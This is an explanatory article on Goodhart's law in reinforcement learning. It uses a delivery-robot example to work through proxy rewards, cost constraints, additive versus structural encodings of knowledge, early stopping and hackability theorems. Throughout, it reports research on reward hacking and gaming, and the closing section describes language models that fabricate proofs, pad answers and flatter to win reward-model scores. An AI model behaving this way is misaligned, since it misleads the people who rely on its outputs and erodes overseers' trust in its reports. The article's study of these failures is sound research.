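# Goodhart's law in learned reward and cost functions, and additive versus structural ways to encode prior knowledge

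## What are proxy rewards and learned costs, and where can prior knowledge be put?

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and shifts towards behaviour that scored well. Designers can seldom write a reward that captures everything they want, so the agent usually trains on an approximation. Past some point, training harder on the approximation can make the real outcome worse, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Designers who expect this can correct the approximation with prior knowledge, meaning whatever they know about the task before training starts, and they can put that knowledge into several parts of the system.

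Suppose a company wants its delivery robot to carry parcels around an office building quickly and to be careful around people. Speed is easy to measure, so the robot's reward counts minutes saved. This is a *proxy reward*, the function the robot actually trains on. The *true reward* would score the robot's behaviour exactly as the company intends, including startled visitors and crushed parcels, but nobody has it in a form that a training program could use. The company may also want a *cost function*, a separate score for harm or rule-breaking that it tries to hold below some limit. For example, the function could add one point each time a person has to jump out of the way. The company can write the reward or the cost by hand, or have a network learn it from people's judgements. A learned cost is only a proxy for the harm, so the limit applies to an approximation of the harm.

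### The decision problem and the occupancy measure

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a tuple $\langle S, A, \tau, \mu, R, \gamma \rangle$. For the robot, $S$ is the set of states (where it is, who stands nearby) and $A$ the set of actions (go forward, turn, wait). The transition function $\tau$ gives the probability of each next state, $\mu$ gives the probability of each starting state, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies below 1 when the task never ends, makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and training is a search for a good one. Following a policy produces a trajectory $\xi$, a sequence of states and actions, whose return is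 the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t).$$

Since chance affects every run, researchers compare policies by their expected return $J(\pi)$, the average of $G$ over the trajectories that the policy produces.

A second description of a policy turns out to be more useful for studying proxies. The occupancy measure is the discounted frequency with which a policy takes each action in each state:

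$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

Expected return is a linear function of this quantity. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so each time step contributes $\gamma^t$ times the probability of each state-action pair times that pair's reward. Collecting the terms by pair instead of by time gives

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} P(s_t = s, a_t = a)\, R(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a) = \eta^{\pi} \cdot R.$$

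For example, suppose the robot faces a single decision that repeats forever. It stands at the lobby door and either cuts through the lobby, for a reward of 1, or takes a detour, for a reward of 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discount weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10. A policy that picks the lobby 70% of the time has an occupancy of 7 for the lobby and 3 for the detour, so its expected return is 7 × 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 8.8.

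Dividing each occupancy by the total for its state recovers the policy (7/10 and 3/10), so for any state the robot visits, one can work with occupancy measures instead of policies. Karwowski and colleagues rely heavily on the fact that the possible occupancy measures in a finite MDP fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. Each reward function, including the true reward and the proxy, is a direction across this solid. Finding the best policy for a reward function means going as far as possible in its direction, which is a linear programming problem.

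### Limits on expected cost

A constrained MDP adds a cost function $c$ and a limit $d$. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, write the problem as

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Cost accumulates in the same way as reward, which is one reason for the formulation's popularity, according to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It also means that expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, $\eta^{\pi} \cdot c$, so the cost limit cuts the polytope with a single hyperplane.

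Suppose somebody has to jump aside on one lobby trip in five. The expected cost of a lobby trip is then 0.2, and a robot that always takes the lobby has a total expected cost of 2. If the company sets $d = 1$, the lobby's occupancy can be at most 5. The best policy within this limit takes the lobby half the time and earns 5 × 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 8, while a robot with no limit earns 10.

This limit applies to the average cost, so it doesn't forbid any particular trip. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes more generally that a positive limit on expected cost permits actions of very high cost if the agent reaches them rarely enough. A stricter alternative, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls an instantaneous constraint, requires $c(s_t,a_t) \le d$ at every step.

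### Fitting a reward model to choices

Where nobody can write the reward by hand, a designer can train a network to predict people's judgements and use its output as the reward. The network is a *reward model*. In the common set-up an annotator looks at two trajectories, here two recordings of the robot at work, and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects these choices to scores. If $\hat{R}(\xi)$ is the total discounted reward that the network assigns to a trajectory, then the model gives the probability that the annotator prefers the first as

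$$\hat{P}(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(\xi_1)}}{e^{\hat{R}(\xi_1)} + e^{\hat{R}(\xi_2)}} = \sigma\big(\hat{R}(\xi_1) - \hat{R}(\xi_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Li and colleagues use the same formula for costs with the sign reversed, since people prefer the trajectory with the lower cost.

Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss. For a clear choice, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's pick. Say the network scores the first recording 2 and the second 1, which gives the first a 73% chance of being picked. If the annotator picks the first, the loss is 0.31 and training pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the annotator picks the second, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, nearly three times as strongly. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores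 settle at the values that best reproduce the choices.

Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 5 to every trajectory's score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. This mostly does not matter for a reward, because the ranking stays the same. But a cost has to be compared with a fixed limit, and pairwise choices alone do not determine the zero point of the scale. Li and colleagues therefore also use a safe or unsafe label for each trajectory. They treat the label as another comparison, between the trajectory and an imaginary one exactly at the limit, with an estimated cost of zero. The probability that a trajectory is safe becomes $\sigma(-\hat{C}(\xi))$, where $\hat{C}$ is the learned cost, and the constraint becomes that the expected learned cost must be zero or less.

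### From monetary targets to reward functions

Goodhart's law began as a remark about central banks. The fullest account is *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person post on a central-banking blog that names no source but appears to be by the British economist Charles Goodhart. According to the post, central banks began setting targets for the money supply in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures chosen as targets. Goodhart commented, in what he meant as a throwaway line, that any pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published a 1976 volume of papers from a conference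 in Sydney the year before, identifies his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the paper that first referred to the law.

The popular wording came two decades later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in an open-scholarship glossary, quotes it: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

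Karwowski and colleagues apply the idea more specifically to reinforcement learning. At first, optimising the proxy also improves the true reward, because the two are correlated across ordinary behaviour. Then the correlation breaks down, and further optimisation lowers the true reward. This rise and fall is the *Goodhart effect*. For example, the robot first saves time by learning shorter routes, which suit everybody, and later saves more time by brushing past people's heels. *Reward hacking* is the broader term for a policy that gains proxy reward while losing true reward, whether or not the true reward improved first. Usage varies, and Karwowski and colleagues treat the Goodhart effect as one instance of what they call *reward gaming*, where an agent finds any unintended way to increase its reward.

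### Where a designer can put knowledge

The company knows things that its reward for speed leaves out, such as that the lobby fills up at noon and that a crushed parcel is worth nothing however early it arrives. It can encode this prior knowledge in two ways. *Additive encoding* adds the knowledge to the objective as an extra term, which other terms can outweigh. *Structural encoding* uses it to limit what the agent can choose, what the function can learn or what behaviour can earn credit, and no term in the objective can outweigh these limits.

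The simplest additive device is an extra reward term. The company pays the robot a small bonus whenever it slows down near a person, and the bonus competes with the minutes saved. (One special kind of bonus, potential-based shaping, pays the discounted change in a function of the state and under stated conditions leaves the best policies as they were.)

A penalty is additive too, because the company subtracts the cost, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the reward. In the lobby example, a trip through the lobby is then worth $1 - 0.2\lambda$ and the detour is worth 0.6, so the robot takes the detour for any weight above 2. Suppose the company picks a weight of 3 and later doubles the reward for speed. The lobby is now worth $2 - 0.6 = 1.4$ and the detour 1.2, so the robot goes through the lobby again even though the penalty hasn't changed.

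A constraint on the same cost, unlike a penalty, counts as structural because raising the reward doesn't loosen it. If expected cost is limited to 1, the lobby's occupancy cannot exceed 5, whether the reward stays the same or doubles. The distinction is slightly less clear in practice because Lagrangian methods, a common way to solve constrained problems, use a penalty whose weight they adjust throughout training. Even then, the problem the designer states is structural, though the method used to solve it is additive.

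The company can also encode its knowledge structurally, by removing an action. Between noon and two, the control software deletes "enter the lobby" from the robot's options, so the robot cannot choose it whatever the reward. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts removing actions with putting safety into the objective, which leaves the agent free to explore every action and state, including unsafe ones.

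A gate between rewards is also a structural way to encode prior knowledge. The company gives the robot a secondary reward, such as one for minutes saved, only when a primary condition holds, such as the parcel arriving intact. The robot may still drive recklessly, but if the parcel arrives broken, a very fast delivery earns no more reward than a slow one.

Prior knowledge can also be put into the learned function itself, through its inputs or its form. If the reward model receives only the delivery time, the parcel's condition and the distance to the nearest person, it cannot learn to reward the colour of the carpet, even if carpet colour predicted the annotators' choices. The company can also fix the shape of the function so that the predicted reward never rises as the robot passes closer to somebody. *Integration of knowledge and data in machine learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2022) describes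 a forecasting network whose final layer guarantees outputs of zero or more, and a cost function with such a layer could never assign a negative cost to an injury. These choices are structural to the extent that they rule something out.

Starting values are hard to classify as additive or structural. The robot can begin training from a policy that already imitates careful human couriers, which adds no term to the objective but also sets no lasting limit on the policy. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) discuss the parallel case of networks whose designers set the weights by hand to represent a body of rules, and they warn that further training may erase the rules altogether. In practice, a starting point counts as additive because the objective can override it. Designers often reinforce it by treating the initial policy as a *reference policy* and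 penalising the agent for straying from it, which is fully additive because the penalty is a term in the objective.

The closest established terms for additive and structural are soft and hard constraints, or soft and hard encodings, though the match is not exact. For d'Avila Garcez and Odense, a soft encoding typically turns knowledge into a loss that training tries to reduce, while a hard encoding follows from the network's architecture, whatever its weights. Chen and Zhang, however, count network layout and the choice of input features as soft constraints, because a network with a sensible layout can still produce an output that breaks the rule. The match is worse in safe reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* classes a limit on expected cost as soft whenever the limit is above the lowest achievable cost, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) likewise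 reserves "hard" for a target of zero cost. The robot's budget of 1 is soft by that usage but structural by the definition above. The soft/hard distinction is about whether a violation can ever happen, while the additive/structural distinction is about whether more reward elsewhere can make up for one.

Neither hard constraints nor soft ones are better in general. Chen and Zhang point out that hard constraints depend on being correct, so in practice only accurate principles are suitable. If the company bans the robot from the lobby during the wrong hours, the robot must still obey. D'Avila Garcez and Odense note that soft encodings can find a compromise when the data contradict the background knowledge. Soft methods also require less work from the designer because, as *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* observes, they need no explicit model of the agent or its surroundings. Engineers often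 combine the two. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) describes limits on a robot's commands as typically hard, while limits on the states it may enter may be soft. The delivery robot, for example, could have a fixed cap on motor power and a penalty for coming too close to people.

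## Why can optimising a proxy harder make the true result worse?

Karwowski and colleagues explain the Goodhart effect with the polytope of occupancy measures, across which the proxy and the true reward are both linear.

### How a training run turns at a wall

Suppose the delivery robot makes two choices on every trip. With probability $x$ it takes a short cut instead of the long corridor, and with probability $y$ it brushes past anybody in its way instead of waiting. The short cut saves a minute and bothers nobody. Brushing past saves 0.2 minutes but upsets people, which the company counts as a loss of 0.7. The proxy, minutes saved, is therefore $x + 0.2y$, and the true reward is $x + 0.2y - 0.7y = x - 0.5y$. Neither choice affects the other, so the polytope is a square in which $x$ and $y$ each run from 0 to 1.

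Training starts at (0.5, 0.1) and uses steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the square that direction is (1, 0.2), so the robot takes the short cut more often and brushes past slightly more people. At the point (1, 0.2), the robot takes the short cut on every trip. That probability cannot exceed 1, so only brushing past more people can still raise the proxy, and training moves along the edge of the square to (1, 1).

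| Stage of training | $(x, y)$ | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| At the wall | (1, 0.2) | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| End | (1, 1) | 1.20 | 0.50 |

The second leg raises the proxy by 0.16 and lowers the true reward by 0.40. Each reward's weights stay fixed, so the relation between the two rewards hasn't changed. The true reward falls because training has already used up the improvement that raised both.

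The same thing can happen in any finite MDP. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90° and training starts inside the polytope, the true reward always rises until training reaches a wall. Steepest ascent then continues along the wall in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The true reward can fall there only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the wall. In the example, these angles are 38° and 11°. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a fall. If the company liked brisk robots and its true reward were $x + 0.5y$, the angle between the rewards would be 15°, still more than 11°, but the true reward would rise all the way to the corner.

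A realistic polytope has many walls, and the path bends at each one it meets. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases along such a path. The path therefore turns further from the proxy's direction, which leaves more room for the true reward to fall. This is why harder optimisation is riskier, while the condition on the angles explains why a closer proxy is safer. The researchers expect real training algorithms to roughly follow steepest ascent, because it resembles gradient-based methods, but they do not prove this.

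### How often the true reward falls

To see how common the effect is, Karwowski and colleagues ran a large experiment on four kinds of small artificial environment: grids with up to 14 squares on a side, grids with a cliff along the bottom edge where the agent might slip, MDPs with random transitions and between 2 and 512 states, and branching trees. In each environment, they drew two reward functions at random. They used one as the true reward and blended in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies, each further from the true reward. They then computed policies that optimised each proxy to different degrees, from a completely random policy to the best policy for that proxy.

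Out of 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a Goodhart effect, defined as any drop in the true reward by the end, however small. The drops were milder for short-sighted agents, which discount later rewards heavily.

The true reward fell in 19.3% of cases even though the agents had exact knowledge of their environments and no learned reward model with gaps in its training data. This is evidence that the Goodhart effect can occur without imperfect knowledge or a flawed reward model. The figure should not be read as the chance that a real project goes wrong. The experiment made its proxies by blending in random numbers, and a thoughtful designer's proxy may be much closer to the true reward than many of these were. On the other hand, a real robot has far more than 512 states, so its training path meets more walls.

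### Stopping early, and what it costs

If the trouble starts at a wall, then one remedy is to stop there. Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for this that doesn't require knowing the true reward, only an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between it and the proxy. Training produces a sequence of policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots$, and should stop at the first $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert M R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert .$$

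The left side is the proxy reward that the next step would gain per unit of distance. On the right, $M R_{\text{proxy}}$ is the proxy's direction after projection onto the space that the polytope occupies, and the bars denote its length. Dividing both sides by this length turns the left side into the cosine of the angle $\varphi$ between the next step and the proxy. The true reward could point anywhere within $\theta$ of the proxy, so in the worst case it makes an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ with the step. The step lowers that worst-case reward when $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90°, which is the same as saying $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem and its proof have it as above.)

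In the robot example, the first leg gains 0.52 over a distance of 0.51, or 1.02 per unit. The second leg would gain 0.16 over a distance of 0.8, or 0.2 per unit. If the company sets $\theta$ at 38°, the threshold is 0.63, so training stops at the wall and keeps a true reward of 0.90. The rule prevents the fall, but the best policy, which is to take the short cut and always wait, would earn 1.0.

In the experiments, the rule prevented the Goodhart effect in every run, but the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in the random MDPs to about 44% in the cliff grids. Losses varied widely between runs. In the random MDPs, the median loss was about 0.1%, so most of the average came from a minority of runs, and in some runs stopping early increased the true reward.

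The rule is pessimistic, so it can give up reward unnecessarily. It stops training as soon as one candidate for the true reward would start to fall, even if nearly all the others would keep rising. A company whose true reward was $x + 0.5y$ would also stop at the wall with $\theta$ at 38°, and would get 1.1 when it could have had 1.5. A smaller $\theta$ avoids this loss, but training can continue too long if the true angle is larger. Suppose the company believes its proxy is within 10° of the true reward, when the real angle is 38°. The threshold drops to 0.18, the second leg passes the test, and the robot ends up at the bad corner, as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data behind a learned reward, or from a slow but trustworthy method of scoring behaviour, such as expert judgement. The rule also requires occupancy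 measures, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

A bound $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward is prior knowledge, which a designer can encode structurally or additively. The stopping rule is structural because it ends optimisation no matter how much more proxy reward is available. Karwowski and colleagues also derive an additive version, which maximises the proxy's return minus a penalty on the part of the policy's occupancy measure that is perpendicular to the proxy. The resulting policy does best against the worst true reward within $\theta$ of the proxy. The penalty's weight grows with $\tan\theta$, so the penalty matters more when the designer trusts the proxy less.

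### Could a proxy be safe to optimise without limit?

Stopping early would be unnecessary if a designer could find a proxy that never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied whether such proxies exist. They call two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

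If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable. Two kinds of proxy meet this condition but are of little interest. A *trivial* proxy gives every policy the same score, and an *equivalent* proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. A designer would like something in between, a simpler reward that ignores some details but never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies.

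Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts all three equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

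These examples assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Once it can clean a room with some probability, even the safe proxies fail. Suppose one robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, while another cleans only the attic, 60% of the time. The proxy that counts the attic and bedroom gives the first robot 0.5 and the second 0.6, but their true rewards are 1.5 and 0.6.

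Skalse and colleagues prove that this failure is general. If a set of policies contains an *open set* (some policy together with every sufficiently small variation on it), then any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on the set are equivalent. The set of all policies contains an open set, as do the set of policies whose return is within some small margin of the best and the set of nearly deterministic policies. The theorem therefore still applies when a designer considers only well-trained agents.

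The proof relies on return being linear in the occupancy measure. Let $f$ be the occupancy measure of a policy in the open set. The occupancy measures with the same proxy return as $f$ form a flat surface through $f$, and those with the same true return form another. If the two surfaces differ, they cross at $f$ and divide the space around it into four wedges. In one of these wedges, the proxy return is higher than at $f$ and the true return is lower. The open set contains every small variation on the policy, so some policy lies in that wedge and the pair is hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore share a single surface and increase on the same side of it. Two linear functions that do this differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant, so they rank all policies identically, including those far from $f$.

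In the delivery example, a robot at (0.5, 0.5) has a proxy reward of 0.6 and a true reward of 0.25. Increasing $y$ by 0.1 raises the proxy reward to 0.62 but lowers the true reward to 0.20. Increasing $y$ by only 0.001 would also move the two rewards in opposite directions, so shrinking the region of allowed policies doesn't prevent this as long as the region has any volume.

The results are more favourable for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues claimed that for any true reward and any finite set containing at least two policies with different occupancy measures, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line.

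The delivery robot has four deterministic policies. The true reward gives 1 for taking the short cut and waiting, 0.5 for taking the short cut and brushing past, 0 for taking the corridor and waiting, and −0.5 for taking the corridor and brushing past. A proxy that counts only short cuts gives these policies 1, 1, 0 and 0. It scores waiting and brushing past equally on each route, but it never reverses the true order of two policies, so it is unhackable on these four. It becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. A robot that takes the short cut half the time and always waits scores 0.5 on both rewards. Switching to taking the short cut 60% of the time and always brushing past raises the proxy reward to 0.6 but lowers the true reward to 0.1.

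The proof of the finite theorem gradually changes the true reward into its negative. This eventually reverses every ranking, and two policies must tie before the first reversal. The reward function at that tie is the proxy, unless all the policies tie. In the example, the weight on $y$ rises from −0.5, and the first ties appear when it reaches 0. Now suppose the set contains only three policies, which differ only in how often they take the short cut. Their occupancy measures lie on a line, and any reward function must rise, fall or stay flat along it. The first tie therefore includes all three policies, and the proxy is trivial. The later paper treats this gap as a minor oversight, since a designer can easily avoid such sets, and the rest of the original proof survives.

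### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite ways. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes stronger assumptions and reaches a much stronger conclusion, that optimising the proxy must eventually do harm. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent them all from rising forever. The proxy counts some of these attributes and omits at least one.

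Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers use the sum of revenue and engagement as the proxy.

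Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, which allows diversity and well-being to be about 6.8 each. The true utility is 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, all four attributes reach 5, where the true utility peaks at 20. The proxy is then 10 and can still increase. If the lowest possible value is zero, the system finishes with revenue and engagement at 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero. The proxy has risen to 14.1, but the true utility has fallen to 14.1, below where it started. In the paper's simulations, every choice of two attributes for the proxy eventually led to a loss of true utility.

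A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. The main condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every utility level, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is closed and bounded.) If some omitted attribute can also fall low enough, then optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level. The main condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. Each further unit of revenue, for example, is worth less than the one before and requires giving up more of the other attributes.

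An incomplete proxy is much more dangerous when the attributes it omits compete with the ones it includes. This happens in the recommender, where attention is limited, but not in the cleaning example, where a robot with no reward for the kitchen has no reason to make it dirty. Prior knowledge about which attributes draw on the same resources can help a designer tell the two situations apart.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is a structural limit that makes the agent hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that each gain in a suitable proxy is a true gain. This works in theory, but the agent must avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. The second is for a person to keep replacing the proxy with one built from the attributes that matter most at that moment. This guarantees improvement only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for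 the person to keep up and never destroys resources needlessly. If the agent might be wasteful, the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately.

### Different ways for a proxy to go wrong

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that can all look like the same law. The mildest is *regressional* Goodhart, where the proxy equals the goal plus some error. A candidate with an outstanding score probably has both real merit and a lucky error. If merit and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a candidate who scores 4 points above average has an expected merit only 2 points above average. Choosing a higher score still helps, but the expected gain in merit is only half the gain in score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone, and rates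 this variant as the easiest to beat because Bayesian statistics can correct for the expected error.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held. At walking speeds, a faster delivery robot is a better one, but at a sprint it can't stop for a child. *Embedded Agency* compares this to the difference between interpolating and extrapolating, and describes it as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. The true reward can also fall without such a change, as it does for the robot in the square, where the relation between the proxy and true rewards is the same at every point.

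In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but the proxy doesn't cause the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to score length, but making an answer longer doesn't make it better. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes *adversarial* Goodhart as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy. An employee who learns that the robot gets credit for early arrivals might enter false departure times.

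Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), classify proxies by the designer's mistake instead. With *misweighting*, the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. With an *ontological* error, the proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, as when the company rewards average speed instead of prompt delivery and the robot takes a long, empty corridor at full speed. With a *scope* error, the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. For example, the company might count upset visitors only on the ground floor, where it has cameras.

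With misweighting, which side of a threshold the weight falls on can matter more than the size of the error. Suppose the company charges the robot $w$ for brushing past people, instead of the correct 0.7. The proxy is then $x + (0.2 - w)y$. For any $w$ above 0.2, the best policy is still to take the short cut and wait, so a charge of 0.3 leads to the same policy as the correct one. A charge of 0.1 leads to the same bad corner as no charge. The company can fix this error by changing one number. Ontological and scope errors usually need a new measurement, because the ground-floor cameras don't record what happens upstairs, whatever weight they are given.

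Pan and colleagues trained agents on hand-built proxies in several environments. According to Skalse and colleagues, reward hacking appeared in 5 of the 9 settings. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) quotes the finding that more capable agents often reached higher proxy reward and lower true reward than less capable ones, sometimes with an abrupt change of behaviour at a threshold. This agrees with the geometry, where the company ends up with 0.90 if a weak optimiser stops at the wall and 0.50 if a strong one reaches the corner.

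### Worst cases and typical proxies

The theorem about open sets proves that a misleading pair of policies exists, but not that training will ever move from one to the other, so it doesn't show that reward hacking is inevitable. For example, the company that penalises brushing past people by 0.3 has the proxy $x - 0.1y$. This proxy is hackable because moving from (0.5, 0) to (0.6, 0.5) raises it from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the true reward from 0.50 to 0.35. Steepest ascent on the proxy doesn't make such a move. From (0.5, 0.1) it goes to (1, 0.05) and then to (1, 0), and the true reward rises from 0.45 to 0.975 to 1.

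Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is strict, arguably too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A pair of policies counts even if training would never discover one of them. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would have a high true reward and a low proxy reward. They worry more about simple policies of this kind, because an agent may find them early, which leads its designers to trust the proxy, and then abandon them as training continues. They suggest that later work should weight each misleading pair by the chance of meeting it in training, or ignore pairs whose true rewards are nearly equal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which counts only a fall in true reward below that of a reference policy,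 and only for proxies that correlate with the true reward.

Knowing how much true return we can lose by optimising a proxy is often more useful than knowing whether the proxy is hackable. If the proxy's reward is wrong by at most $e$ for every action in every state, then the expected return of any policy is wrong by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, because return is linear in reward and the occupancies add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The true return of the best policy for the proxy is therefore at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$ below the best possible. With $e = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the company can lose at most 0.2, even though the proxy is almost certainly hackable.

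*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has a comparable result for errors in an agent's model of its environment. It counts a disagreement about two policies only if one is better by more than $\varepsilon$ under the model and the other is better by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such disagreement can occur when $1/(1-\gamma) < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any set of next states. Since $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans, the guarantee covers a shorter horizon when the model is less accurate.

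Bounds like these require the error to be small everywhere, including in situations nobody has examined, and a designer usually can't guarantee that. When errors vary, the largest ones matter most, because a strong optimiser searches for high scores and a large error can produce one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. It distinguishes a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which optimising too hard is merely useless for the true goal, from a *strong* one, under which it does harm. Long tails make Goodhart's law more likely to apply. Two proxies with the same average error can therefore behave very differently under hard optimisation, and checking a proxy on ordinary behaviour reveals little about the tail of its error distribution.

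The 19.3% and the 5 out of 9 are also not estimates of how often a careful designer's proxy fails, because Karwowski and colleagues drew their rewards at random and Pan and colleagues constructed theirs to study misspecification.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that anyone who optimises a reward must prevent hacking by limiting the set of possible policies or by limiting the optimisation. By their own theorem, limiting the policies can still leave a proxy hackable. A cap on how often the robot may brush past people, say $y \le 0.2$, cuts the square down to a rectangle, but the rectangle still contains an open set, so minutes saved remains a hackable proxy. The cap still helps, because training now ends at (1, 0.2) instead of (1, 1), which raises the true reward from 0.50 to 0.90.

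## How do learned rewards fail, and does a penalty for leaving a trusted policy prevent it?

A reward model's errors tend to be small for behaviour that annotators compared many times and can be large for anything else. Optimising hard against the model tends to produce behaviour for which its errors are large.

### Why training finds the worst errors

Suppose the delivery company's reward model scores 1,000 ways of delivering a parcel, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. Annotators saw plenty of recordings of 990 of them, so those scores are wrong by at most 0.1. They saw nothing like the other ten, and each of those scores is independently 3 too high or 3 too low, with equal probability. The large errors average out to zero, and the model is accurate on 99% of the deliveries. But the chance that it overrates at least one of the ten is $1 - 2^{-10}$, or 99.9%. An overrated delivery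 scores at least 3, while none of the 990 can score above 1.1. A robot that picks the highest score will therefore almost certainly pick a delivery whose score is 3 too high.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in language models. Strong optimisation moves a model towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. They hypothesise that this happens partly because a reward model compresses truthfulness, tone, safety and much else into one number. A valid proof and a fabricated one can therefore get the same score, and the fabricated one is easier to produce. They use the same hypothesis to explain padded answers and flattery.

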